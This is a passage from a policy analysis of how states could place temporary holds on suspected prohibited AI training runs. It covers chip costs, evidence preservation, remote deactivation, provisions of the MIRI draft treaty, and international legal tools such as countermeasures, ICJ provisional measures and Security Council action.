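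Providers could also act before a run passed the cap. Ansari describes a proposal for them to count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. But a provider can't suspend access to chips that the customer owns or rents from another provider abroad. Suspension therefore works better against a company than against a government with its own data centre.

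### What idle chips cost

Idle chips cost money even when a checkpoint has saved the training run. If the chips are rented, 10,000 of them cost $240,000 a day for every dollar of hourly rent per chip. Rents vary by contract and change quickly, but at an assumed round figure of $3 an hour, 10,000 idle chips would cost $720,000 a day, or about $5 million a week, and 100,000 would cost about $50 million a week. A company that owns its chips would record a smaller loss. At the 2025 purchase price of about $31,000 per chip, spread over four years, 10,000 chips lose about $214,000 of their value each day.

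Money can make up for these losses, and probably for the salaries of idle engineers, but customers are harder to recover. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with AI models, warns that a shutdown hurts users as well as the developer, and that developers will become less willing to withdraw a model once many other services depend on it. It adds that cautious companies may fall behind less cautious ones, and suggests that developers may need outside support before they will accept shutdowns.

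A recent delay gives some idea of how far behind a developer might fall. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to improve security and alignment, and moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related projects (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

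When the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added the delay to its model of AI progress, the median result was that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two to three days later. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers this a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues while the training run is delayed. Lifland expects a larger effect from a different measure that Anthropic is trying, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI capabilities research. If applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, this wait would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks.

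If the effect scaled with time, a two-week hold on a single run would set an innocent developer back by a day or less. Holding a guilty developer's run would gain A no more time than that, unless inspectors used the two weeks to find out what the run was. Stopping every chip in the building would also stop the experiments that Anthropic was free to continue, so it would delay a guilty developer more but also do more harm to an innocent one.

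The estimate comes from a model with very uncertain inputs and concerns a delay the company planned itself. It also measures the arrival of dangerous capabilities, not the loss of customers or investors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company told to stop by a rival's government would probably also consider six weeks a substantial delay.

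### Keeping the evidence

A sudden power cut can destroy some of the best evidence of what the chips were doing, because it erases their working memory and any log entries the servers have not yet written to disk. It would be better to save a checkpoint, copy the logs to sealed storage, and then turn off the AI servers, leaving the machines that hold the records running.

B will not want to give A a copy of its model, but it can give A a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the model file. Changing even one number in the file changes the hash, but the hash reveals practically nothing about the weights. If B deposits the hash with a third party on the first day of the hold, inspectors can later confirm that the checkpoint they are examining is the one B hashed.

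The hash can't show that B handed over the right file. Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger check, in which the operator keeps a full record of each run, including its data, settings, random seeds and successive checkpoints. Inspectors repeat short stretches in a data centre that both sides trust and check whether they get the same weights. The chips could also occasionally log and sign hashes of their own memory, which would make a false record harder to fake. Operators could start keeping such records now, but in 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that the repeat runs were one to five years away, and they were unsure how well the checks would resist deliberate deception.

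Existing rules give little guidance on stopping and restarting AI systems. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven had binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully explained what to preserve or when a hold could be lifted and the system restarted.

### Chips and copies out of reach

A lapsed licence stops a chip even if nobody knows where it is, unlike a power cut or a cloud suspension. But the millions of chips already sold were not built to require licences. Developers can increasingly train one model at several sites, so stopping work at one site may only slow a training run down.

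Copies are a harder problem. If B keeps a checkpoint at a second site with enough chips, it can resume the run there with little more than an ordinary restart, and the hold will have delayed it by only a few hours. Copies of finished models are harder still to control, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett and colleagues warn that once the weights of a powerful model have spread, preventing their use is very difficult. Petrie and colleagues propose that chips encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can read them, which would make a copied checkpoint useless on any others. This too depends on hardware that doesn't exist yet. For now, the best protection is to monitor what leaves the site from the moment the hold begins.

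### Who controls the switch

The main objection to remote off-switches is political. A government that could disable another country's chips could use that power in a trade dispute or a war, and Ansari expects many states to find this unacceptable. They may also suspect that the chips contain a hidden switch. Petrie and colleagues would address that suspicion by publishing the designs and letting every party monitor the manufacturing.

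Their answer to the main objection is shared control, with licences that need signatures from several governments. The effect depends on how many signatures are required. If one out of seven is enough, B can license itself. If all seven are necessary, any one government can shut down B's chips by refusing to sign. If four are necessary, B cannot license itself, and stopping the chips takes four refusals.

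Sharing control through signed licences does not work for two countries by themselves. If a licence needs both American and Chinese signatures, each country can switch off the other's chips, and if it needs only one, neither can stop the other. A third party that both countries trust would have to hold the deciding key. Ansari rates shared cryptographic control of training runs as speculative, with no prototype and no settled answer to what happens when a signatory fails to respond.

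Petrie and colleagues also suggest limiting the effects of refusing a licence. Chips without a licence could still work in small groups or run models that the parties had approved in advance, so a mistaken or hostile refusal would not shut down hospitals along with the suspected run. But the chips would need these exceptions built in from the start, and the parties could not reliably fix a loophole later.

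Verified shutdown largely avoids the objection, because B turns off its own chips and foreigners only watch. It is also the only method that can stop a government's own data centre with today's equipment. But it requires B's cooperation, which is unlikely on day five unless B has already agreed to the procedure.

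## What draft AI agreements provide before a violation is established

Any procedure for a hold would have to be in the agreement from the start. The MIRI draft, which sets the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, has fifteen articles, nearly all with a commentary. No government has negotiated it. Scher and colleagues call many of its numbers guesses and concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet, so the draft is no evidence of what the United States or China would sign. It is still useful because it shows that several rules that look sensible separately do not work together.

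### From complaint to finding

Suppose A and B have both joined the agreement when A starts to suspect the warehouse. Under Article XI, A notifies B and the Executive Council. The Council governs the agreement and at first has only two members, the United States and China. B has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, allows ten days for an explanation, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long.

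If the explanation does not satisfy A, A can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. Article X also seems to let A ask for one straight away if A has credible information. Once the Council agrees, B has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, a form of exit monitoring.

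The Council can use Article XI to restrict B's AI work, make B give up chips or call for sanctions only after it has determined that B broke the agreement. Until then, neither of these two articles stops the chips in the warehouse.

Exit monitoring also has a gap, because it covers people and vehicles but not data. To close it, the clause would also have to cover network cables. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry out of the building in about 27 minutes.

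The draft does contain holds, but an accusation is not what sets them off:

| Measure | What sets it off | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pause of a declared training run (Article IV) | Monitoring shows worrying abilities or behaviour | When the technical body considers the run safe |
| Halt of chip production (Article VI) | Nobody can track a factory's output, or nobody does | When the technical body accepts the tracking |
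| Remote deactivation, if the chips allow it (Article VII) | Nobody can verify compliance | Not stated |
| Power-off under continuous checks (Article VII) | Verification methods are not good enough | Not stated |
| Protective Actions, up to military force (Article XII) | Credible evidence of prohibited development | When the coalition certifies that the activity has ceased, when the target gives up the chips, or when the acting state decides that the threat has passed |

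The technical body, the agreement's staff of specialists led by a Director-General, can pause a declared run. This power is the closest thing in the draft to an ordinary interim measure, since it stops one run without a finding against anyone. However, the pause has no end date and lasts until the technical body is satisfied.

From the start, anyone who wants to move AI chips must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, although the technical body would normally approve transfers between parties. Because this rule applies to every shipment, a delay is weak evidence that anyone suspects the buyer.

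Article IV also requires a government that discovers a run above the cap to report and halt it, and the run can resume only with the technical body's approval. This would help if a company broke the cap without its government's knowledge, but not if the government of B had ordered the run itself.

### The deadlines and the cap

These deadlines are short for diplomacy, but a training run on 100,000 chips passes the cap in 2.8 hours, long before B has to acknowledge a complaint. Scher and colleagues calculate nearly the same speed for real training because they assume a low-precision number format that doubles a chip's rate, offsetting the half it loses to waiting.

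The table below shows how many chips it would take to complete an entire run within each of the draft's deadlines. The last row adds the 24 hours for access to the five days for an explanation. It leaves out the time the Council would take to decide on an inspection, because the draft sets no deadline for that decision.

| Time allowed | Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP | Cap of 10²⁵ FLOP | Cap of 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
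| 24 hours (access to the site) | 11,600 chips | 116,000 chips | 11.6 million chips |
| 36 hours (acknowledgement) | 7,700 chips | 77,000 chips | 7.7 million chips |
| 5 days (explanation) | 2,300 chips | 23,000 chips | 2.3 million chips |
| 6 days (explanation, then access) | 1,900 chips | 19,000 chips | 1.9 million chips |

A hidden cluster of 2,300 chips could therefore start a run on the day of the complaint and reach the draft's cap before B had to explain anything. A cluster that size is also far too small for satellites to detect reliably.

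The warehouse run is ten times larger than the cap, so the procedure does a little better there. A's analysts reach their conclusion at the end of day five. If B takes its full five days to answer and the Council then agrees at once to an inspection, the inspectors enter at the end of day eleven, when the run is 95% complete and has about 14 hours left. If A skips the complaint and the Council again agrees at once, the inspectors enter at the end of day six, when the run is about half complete.

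Inspectors would have little to prove once inside a suspected site. Article V requires every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility, so ten thousand chips in an undeclared warehouse violate the agreement even if they really are running a translation service. Scher and colleagues point out that a data centre is unmistakable from the inside. This rule probably helps inspectors confirm a violation more than any deadline in the draft does, because they can recognise a data centre on sight, while finding out what its chips computed might take months.

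The deadlines would suit a higher cap better. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed set a strict limit on the size of a training run, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer would need 2.3 million chips to reach the limit in five days, more than a tenth of the world's frontier AI chips.

Two of the proposals, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, combine that cap with a limit on computing speed. The limits are 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second respectively, or about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A cluster within the speed limit would need at least 3.2 years to reach the cap under the first proposal and 116 days under the second, so a five-day deadline leaves ample time in both cases. A cheat would ignore the speed limit as well, but the oversized cluster would itself be a violation, which inspectors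 can detect by counting chips.

The drawback is that much larger models become legal. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP uses about 250 times as much computation as DeepSeek-R1 did. Scher and colleagues fear that after a few more years of better algorithms, danger might begin near 10²⁴ FLOP. In that case, the extra time for diplomacy would come from allowing dangerous models that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

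### Holds that follow an accusation and holds that follow doubt

An agreement could let an accusation trigger a hold. A would name the warehouse and present its evidence to a third party, and B would have to shut the chips down until inspectors had reported. Only accused sites would bear the burden. But B's leaders would have to yield to a public accusation from a rival that might gain from making it. If the suspicion proved false, both governments would still have to deal with the consequences of A's accusation.

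Article VII, by contrast, requires an owner to put certain chips under verified shutdown if the technical body judges that its methods cannot give enough assurance that the chips are not doing prohibited work. This judgment concerns the methods, so nobody has to suspect the owner. The rule for chip factories in Article VI works the same way.

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare controls that act before a violation to income tax that an employer withholds from wages, and controls that act afterwards to the collection of back taxes. Few employees take withholding as an insult, since it happens to everyone, but a demand for back taxes is more likely to offend.

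A hold triggered by missing assurance is therefore much less accusatory than the other kind. It is also harder to mistake for the start of an attack if it covers every site of the same type and the parties know the grounds for it in advance. It largely avoids the deadline problem too, because chips that are already off cannot finish a run while governments correspond.

This costs innocent owners money. In the earlier example, 200 monitored sites produce ten false alarms a year. Suppose each site has 10,000 chips, which rent for about $5 million a week at the rate assumed earlier. If each false alarm leads to a two-week hold, innocent sites lose 20 weeks of operation a year, worth $100 million. If instead the available methods are inadequate at 20 of the sites, and those sites stay off for six months while engineers develop better methods, the loss is 520 weeks of operation, or $2.6 billion,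 most or all of it at sites that have done nothing wrong.

The numbers are invented, but six months may be optimistic. Scher and colleagues accept an estimate of two to five years for developing chips that outsiders could monitor securely. Until then, they expect that a data centre would need inspectors on site all the time or would have to stay off. Most commercial operators could probably tolerate inspectors. A military data centre might not be able to, and it would then face a shutdown that it could not end by behaving well, because lifting the shutdown would depend on other people developing the chips.

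The draft softens this by allowing less physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites, though Scher and colleagues admit that other parties may find the difference unfair. This allowance would also put the technical body under the most pressure to accept weak assurance at the sites where strong assurance matters most.

Article VII also lets the technical body restrict the network between chips instead of shutting them down. If this worked, it would greatly reduce the loss to innocent owners. Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that such limits will be useful for long, citing Google DeepMind research in which large-scale training produced comparable models with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

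Missing assurance can only trigger a hold on chips that B has declared. A warehouse that officially contains no AI chips has no verification equipment that could fail to provide assurance, so a hold there requires someone or something to identify the site as suspect. An agreement would therefore need both types of hold, with the accusatory type reserved for undeclared sites, where A's evidence is likely to be weakest.

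### A veto for the main suspects

The draft's procedures can bind every country except the United States and China, the two whose conduct matters most. They are the only members of the Executive Council, which decides by consensus, so either can block an inspection of itself or a finding that it broke the agreement. The Council also controls remote deactivation, so neither country could be the target without its own consent. Each can veto the technical body's decisions too, which would seem to include an order to turn off its own chips.

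Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because no agreement could work without both countries, and because they expect each to rely on its own intelligence anyway. The technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments. This gives A better evidence but does not give its inspectors access.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a different rule. Its council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and can approve an inspection by majority, so eight votes could open a site in the United States or China. The deadlines are the same, but the article on verifying chip use does not mention remote deactivation. The majority rule would give better access if the great powers accepted it, but they may well refuse. The text offers little guidance on that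 point, since its authors describe themselves as neither policymakers nor experts in international law.

A state that cannot get an inspection under the consensus rule can still use Article XII, which allows any party to take Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, or is about to. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. Protective Actions need no prior approval and include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes.

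Article XII describes them as a last resort, to be used after trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. But none of those earlier measures stops a training run whose chips are already in place. The draft also waives the sequence in emergencies and time-sensitive situations, which would cover almost every suspicion, because a run can pass the cap in three hours or five days.

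The Council reviews each Protective Action, but that review also needs consensus, so the United States could block a finding against itself if it bombed a Chinese data centre by mistake. Parties promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action or treat it as a provocation. It is hard to imagine a government keeping that promise after an attack on a business it knew was lawful.

If the United States or China suspects the other of a violation, the draft provides for an exchange of letters, then sanctions, then force. It does not include a temporary hold that the suspected country has agreed to in advance.

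Article XII already contains much of the wording needed for a hold. A state that takes a Protective Action must publish its purpose, the specific sites and activities it targets, and the conditions for ending it, and must commit to stopping once those conditions are met. These would be good rules for a hold if a fixed expiry date were added. They would also be more useful for a hold than for a Protective Action such as an air strike, which cannot be undone the way a power cut to a data centre can.

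Another provision in the draft could be a model for a hold that might avoid the veto at first. If delay would be a security risk, the Director-General may immediately tighten the training cap, the limit on unmonitored clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. An agreement could give the Director-General the same power over a single named site, perhaps for a week, during which a suspect could not veto the hold but after which it could block an extension. The United States and China would have to trust the Director-General much more than the present draft requires.

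A party can also use a veto against a suspected violator if chips are off by default. Under Article IV, declared runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP cannot begin until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved them in writing, so either side can block a run. If every large data centre needed such approval to keep operating, A could impose a hold on B by declining to renew its approval. But B could do the same to A, with or without a reason, as with operating licences that need every government's signature.

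### Triggers that need no accuser

Between them, the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey include most of the tools for a hold. Six include challenge inspections, four include kill-switches, and three include operating licences that work without an internet connection. Four combine challenge inspections with at least one of these two ways of stopping chips from outside. The survey doesn't cover what evidence would justify using these tools, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should trigger a response to a violation and who should decide.

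The pause button proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose cap is 10²⁵ FLOP, would allow some action before a violation is established. In normal conditions, chips would get new operating licences automatically. The authority could refuse renewal if a chip had moved to a prohibited country, had links to a disallowed user or fell under new export controls. An authority can often establish these facts without deciding whether anyone has run a prohibited training job. A could have used such a rule against the missing consignment of chips on day five, if the chips had needed licences and the agreement had treated missing chips as grounds for refusal.

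The proposal would also have chips stop automatically when a run reaches its permitted amount of computation. This would not require an official to suspect anyone, and a developer who stayed under the cap would lose nothing. However, a developer could evade the cap by dividing one large run into several that each look small enough. To prevent this, the chips would have to pass along signed records of how much computation had gone into each intermediate result, but the technology to do so is still years away.

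In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), a proposal from Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. They argue that states tend not to demand a challenge inspection when a great power backs the suspect, so an AI treaty should not depend on a state being willing to accuse another. They suggest continuously monitoring power grids, chip exports and cloud use, with anomalies automatically triggering an inspection.

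In the treaties between two states that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international institution about 47% of the time, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues think governments find it harder to dismiss these inspectors' findings as political. The MIRI draft is meant for nearly every country but relies heavily on American and Chinese inspectors, so any alarm would look like one rival accusing the other.

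An automatic trigger would avoid the veto only if the treaty also took the decision to inspect away from the Council. B could still refuse to admit inspectors, but it would then be refusing a procedure it had accepted in advance, and it could not blame a rival for ordering the inspection.

The Uppsala trigger leads to an inspection rather than a hold, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave its calibration for later work. How sensitive the trigger should be depends on what follows an alarm. The earlier example of 200 sites produced about twelve alarms a year, which would fit within the MIRI draft's limit of twenty challenge inspections a year in any one country. A stricter trigger that caught 60% of violators instead of 90%, and flagged 1% of innocent sites instead of 5%, would produce about three alarms a year, of which one would usually be real. But it would miss four violators every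 five years instead of one. A treaty could use both settings, sending inspectors after every alarm and stopping the chips only when the stricter trigger also went off.

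## What international law permits before a breach is proved

If A and B had agreed to the cap but not to any hold, A would have to justify stopping B's chips or cargo on day five under general international law. There are several possible justifications, which differ mainly in what A has to show, from no evidence against B at all to an actual breach. Court orders require something in between, but they usually take weeks.

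### Withdrawing what A never promised

A government does not need to prove a breach before taking a measure that violates none of its own obligations. If the measure is unfriendly, lawyers call it retorsion. The International Law Commission (2001), the UN body of legal experts that drafted the standard rules on states' responsibility for breaches, gives embargoes, limits on diplomatic contact and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples. On suspicion alone, A could stop selling chips to B or order its cloud companies to lock out customers in B within hours.

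A can use retorsion only where it has made no promise to the contrary, and large trading nations have made many such promises. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members to ban exports to one another. Governments that restrict chip exports rely on an exception for measures they consider necessary for their essential security interests. A WTO panel decided in 2019 that it could review such claims to some extent, but the United States disputes this.

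An AI agreement could leave even less room for retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts). Access to chips is an obvious reward for joining, and once a state has promised to let chips through, stopping a shipment on suspicion breaks that promise.

Retorsion also gives an innocent B the least protection. A need not give a reason, keep the measure proportionate or end it when the suspicion proves unfounded. Unless A volunteered its reasons and a condition for lifting the measure, B would have trouble telling whether A was responding to the warehouse or continuing the dispute over chip exports.

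### Breaking a promise in reply to a breach

If state A has promised to keep supplying state B's companies with cloud services, cutting off one of those companies is unlawful unless it qualifies as a countermeasure. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that international law excuses because it responds to another state's prior breach and aims to make that state comply. The International Law Commission set out the conditions in Articles 49 to 53 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Courts and governments treat these articles as the main guide to the law, although they are not a treaty.

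Countermeasures are lawful only in response to an actual breach. A state that takes them "acts at its peril", in the Commission's words, and a sincere mistake does not excuse it. If the warehouse really runs a translation service, A has broken international law and owes B reparation. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, reports some debate about whether a reasonable belief in a breach should be enough. The Commission says it is not, though some have suggested that good faith might reduce a state's responsibility.

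This liability works like the bond in the stapler case. In the decision model, compensation adds to A's expected loss only when B is innocent. With *h* = 4 and compensation worth 10, holding is better than waiting only when *p* is above about 0.16, rather than 0.05. That would discourage holds based on very slight suspicion, but only if A expects to be made to pay.

The best-known case began in 1978, when Pan Am resumed flights from the American west coast to Paris, with passengers changing to a smaller plane in London. France considered the change of plane a breach of its 1946 aviation agreement with the United States. In early May, French police sent a plane back to London without letting the passengers off, and on 4 May the United States proposed binding arbitration, according to Quimbee's *Case concerning the Air Services Agreement of 27 March 1946*. The United States also ordered Air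 France to stop its flights to Los Angeles.

That December, the arbitrators ruled that Pan Am could change planes in London as long as the service was continuous, and that the American measures were lawful. One passage of their award, published by the United Nations as *Case Concerning Air Service Agreement*, seems to let a state act on its own view that a breach has occurred. The Commission rejects that reading, pointing out that France was in fact in breach.

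The arbitrators accepted a rough match between the two sides' measures, admitting that they could judge proportionality only very approximately. They considered the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses. By that standard, suspending one company's cloud accounts in response to a secret training run would probably be proportionate, but cutting off every customer in B would be much harder to defend.

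The arbitrators were more worried about escalation. They wrote that a countermeasure ought to be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party". They thought France had understandably misread the American measures, which might have been simple reciprocity, pressure for a faster settlement or a warning to other countries. They doubted that the officials responsible had thought very carefully about which purpose the measures served.

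The law can even lead to escalation. If B is innocent, A's hold is itself a breach, so B may take countermeasures against A. Each government decides for itself whether it has suffered a breach, and both can sincerely believe they are acting lawfully.

### How reversible, and how soon

Countermeasures must be temporary, and A must end them once B complies. Their effects should also be reversible "as far as possible". According to the Commission's final commentary, reprinted with later rulings in ILSA's *Countermeasures*, a state with a choice of effective measures should pick one that lets it resume its obligations afterwards. Countermeasures may not be used to punish, and irreparable damage could amount to punishment. Dias adds that the state does not have to choose the most reversible option. Locking a cloud account fits this rule well, although the customer cannot recover the lost time.

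The leading judgment on these limits, the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros Project* (1997), arose from a 1977 treaty between Hungary and Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, fearing damage to the environment. Czechoslovakia built a substitute on its own territory and in October 1992 diverted most of the river into it. The Court held that Hungary had broken the treaty, but that the diversion was disproportionate and therefore not a lawful countermeasure, so it did not need to decide whether the diversion was reversible. One judge dissented, considering the diversion fully justified while Hungary persisted in its breach (International Court of Justice, 1997). A state can find it hard to predict what a court will consider proportionate, even with years of evidence and argument.

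The Court also ruled that diverting the water broke the treaty, but that building the substitute was only preparation and did not. It therefore found that Hungary had acted prematurely when it tried to terminate the treaty in May 1992, five months before the diversion. In the warehouse example, if the agreement only limits the size of training runs, B breaks it on day two, when the run passes the cap. A countermeasure on day one would be unlawful even if A had read B's plans, because states may not take countermeasures in anticipation of a breach, as Dias explains.

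When a state may respond can depend on the agreement's wording. Under the MIRI draft's rule on declaring clusters, failing to declare the warehouse is itself a breach, so A could respond before the run starts.

Hungary also pleaded necessity, a defence that does not depend on a breach by the other side. A state may set aside an obligation if that is the only means of protecting an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The Court accepted that the environment could be an essential interest, but found the danger too uncertain and noted that Hungary had other ways to deal with it. If A feared a dangerous AI model, it could plead necessity without proving that B had broken the agreement. It would still have to prove the danger, and it would face the same problem as Hungary because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous.

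Before taking countermeasures, a state must normally call on the other side to comply, announce the measures and offer to negotiate. Article 52 lets it skip the announcement and the offer for urgent steps that preserve its rights. The Commission mentions temporary asset freezes, since a warned government could empty its bank accounts first. An AI developer warned of a hold could copy its checkpoint just as fast. The state imposing the hold would still have to call on the other state to stop, but it could do that in the same hour.

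An earlier draft put these urgent steps in a separate category, "interim measures of protection". Dias reports that several governments objected, partly because they could not see a clear difference from ordinary countermeasures. As a result, the law has no milder category for a hold that A imposes only while it checks for a breach, and an urgent freeze requires an actual breach, just as a long embargo does.

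A hold may also harm companies that have rights of their own. In *Corn Products International v. Mexico* (2008), Mexico defended a tax as a countermeasure against the United States. The arbitral tribunal decided that American investors held separate rights under the North American trade agreement, which a dispute between the governments could not remove. A foreign company with a stake in a suspended data centre might likewise claim compensation from A, even if B had breached the agreement.

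### Suspending the agreement itself

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties, lets a state suspend a treaty after a material breach, meaning a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Training past the cap would surely qualify. Article 60 also lets any party suspend its own duties if one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others, a rule that fits arms control well.

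Suspension does not stop B's chips, however. It frees A from its own promises, so A could also start a prohibited run or turn away B's inspectors. Either step would make matters worse if the suspicion were false.

Suspension is also slow. Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires written notice and normally a wait of at least three months, during which 10,000 chips could do about 78 times as much computation as the cap allows. The notice can be shorter in cases of special urgency, but the article sets no minimum. Hungary gave Czechoslovakia six days. Suspension is therefore unsuitable for a suspicion that A expects to settle within weeks. The United States has never ratified the Convention, though it accepts much of it as customary law.

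### Orders from a court

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, can order provisional measures before it decides a case, and the applicant does not have to prove a breach to obtain them. The court considers whether it appears to have jurisdiction, whether the rights the applicant claims are plausible, and whether there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm to those rights.

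The warehouse case would probably meet most of these tests. A's right to have B respect the cap would be clear from the agreement, and once a model is finished and copied, no judgment can undo it. But the Court can only hear cases between states that have consented to its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s and China has not given one, so the agreement would need a clause giving the Court jurisdiction.

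The International Court of Justice can work quickly. In March 1999 Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, the next day. The Court issued an order within about a day, without a hearing, but Arizona executed him anyway. American officials had argued that such orders were not binding. In 2001 the Court ruled in *LaGrand* that they are binding.

Most orders take longer. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025) discusses the three later cases in this table. The last column shows how much computation 10,000 chips could do before each order, as a multiple of the 10²⁴ FLOP cap.

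| Case | Request | First order | Days | Computation, in caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany v. United States | 2 March 1999 | 3 March 1999 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Ukraine v. Russia | 26 February 2022 | 16 March 2022 | 18 | 16 |
| South Africa v. Israel | 29 December 2023 | 26 January 2024 | 28 | 24 |
| The Gambia v. Myanmar | 11 November 2019 | 23 January 2020 | 73 | 63 |

Ukraine applied to the Court two days after the full-scale invasion and received an order 18 days later. Even that would be too slow for the warehouse. If A applied on day five, the order would arrive on day 23, eleven days after the run had ended. The Court's president can ask the parties not to do anything in the meantime that would defeat an order, and did so within days in Ukraine's case, but this request is not binding.

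After a court orders provisional measures, states still have to comply. Garay and colleagues write that Russia, Israel and Myanmar have largely ignored the orders against them. Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) reports that states have complied with the substance of provisional measures in around 50% of cases since 2001, and *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* adds that the rate is falling. In the decision model, a hold that half its targets ignore has an *r* of at least 0.5. Such a hold can be the best option only if *h* is no higher than about 19, compared with 30 when *r* is 0.2. The 50% figure comes from a modest number of very different disputes, so it is only a rough guide to how a government would treat an order about AI.

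By contrast, states have obeyed every order from the Court to report on their compliance, according to Völkerrechtsblog. In December 2025 the Court changed its rules to make these reports public from February 2026 (Open Legal Blog Archive, *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports*, 2026). A government that would ignore an order to switch off 10,000 chips might therefore still answer an order to account for them. Its answer could be false, though, because the state writes its own report.

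The Court can order interim measures before it settles whether it has jurisdiction, so it sometimes issues orders in cases it later finds it cannot fully decide. It ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, and later found that it had no jurisdiction over two of Ukraine's core claims. The Court also does not require the applicant to post a bond, so a state that stops using its chips under an order and then wins the case has no bond from which to recover its losses.

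The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has a similar power under Article 290 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and can use it while the parties are still setting up an arbitral panel. Its best-known orders end detentions rather than impose them. In 2012 Ghana detained an Argentine naval ship, the *Libertad*, over a debt claim. The tribunal ordered the ship's release 31 days after Argentina asked, and Ghana let it go within a week.

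The interim measures in a dispute over land reclamation by Singapore were closer to an inspection. In 2003, Malaysia wanted the work stopped. The tribunal told the two countries to set up a group of independent experts to study the effects, and told Singapore not to work in a way that might cause irreparable harm. The experts' findings helped the two governments to settle. This worked partly because the building site was in plain view and the work was slow. If a training run lasts twelve days, a group with a year to report would finish too late to help.

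### The Security Council

Article 40 of the UN Charter comes closest to describing what this report calls an interim measure. Before deciding on sanctions or force, the UN Security Council may call on the parties to take provisional measures that keep a situation from getting worse. The measures do not prejudice the parties' rights, claims or position, so B could shut down the warehouse without admitting anything, and A could accept the shutdown without dropping its accusation. The Council must take account of any failure to comply.

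The Security Council can act without proof of a breach, and even if there is no agreement to breach. It needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. It can act quickly if its members agree. On 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council cited Article 40 of the UN Charter in demanding that Iraq withdraw, but Iraq stayed until a war drove it out. The Council also cited the article in resolution 1696 of 2006, which demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment.

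For an AI agreement, the veto matters more than how quickly the Security Council can act. A permanent member that is party to a dispute must abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Article 40, so the United States and China could each block a measure against itself or a friendly state. The veto also weakens the International Court of Justice, whose judgments the Council has the power to enforce. Garay and colleagues point out that the Council has never enforced one.

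### A trade rule for thin evidence

In trade law, governments have already agreed to let one another act on insufficient evidence. The WTO's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, known as the SPS Agreement, covers food safety and the diseases and pests of animals and plants. Members must normally base import restrictions on these grounds on a scientific risk assessment. If the scientific evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows a member to restrict imports provisionally, using whatever relevant information is available. The member must then look for the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable period.

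Japan required exporters of apples, cherries and other produce to show separately for each variety that their treatment killed the codling moth, an insect pest. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 1999 that Article 5.7 did not protect this requirement, because Japan had neither sought the right information nor reviewed the measure in time, despite having about four years. Japan lost a later dispute over a bacterial disease of apples because there was already plenty of scientific evidence. Article 5.7 covers a shortage of evidence, not doubts that remain after scientists have studied a question thoroughly.

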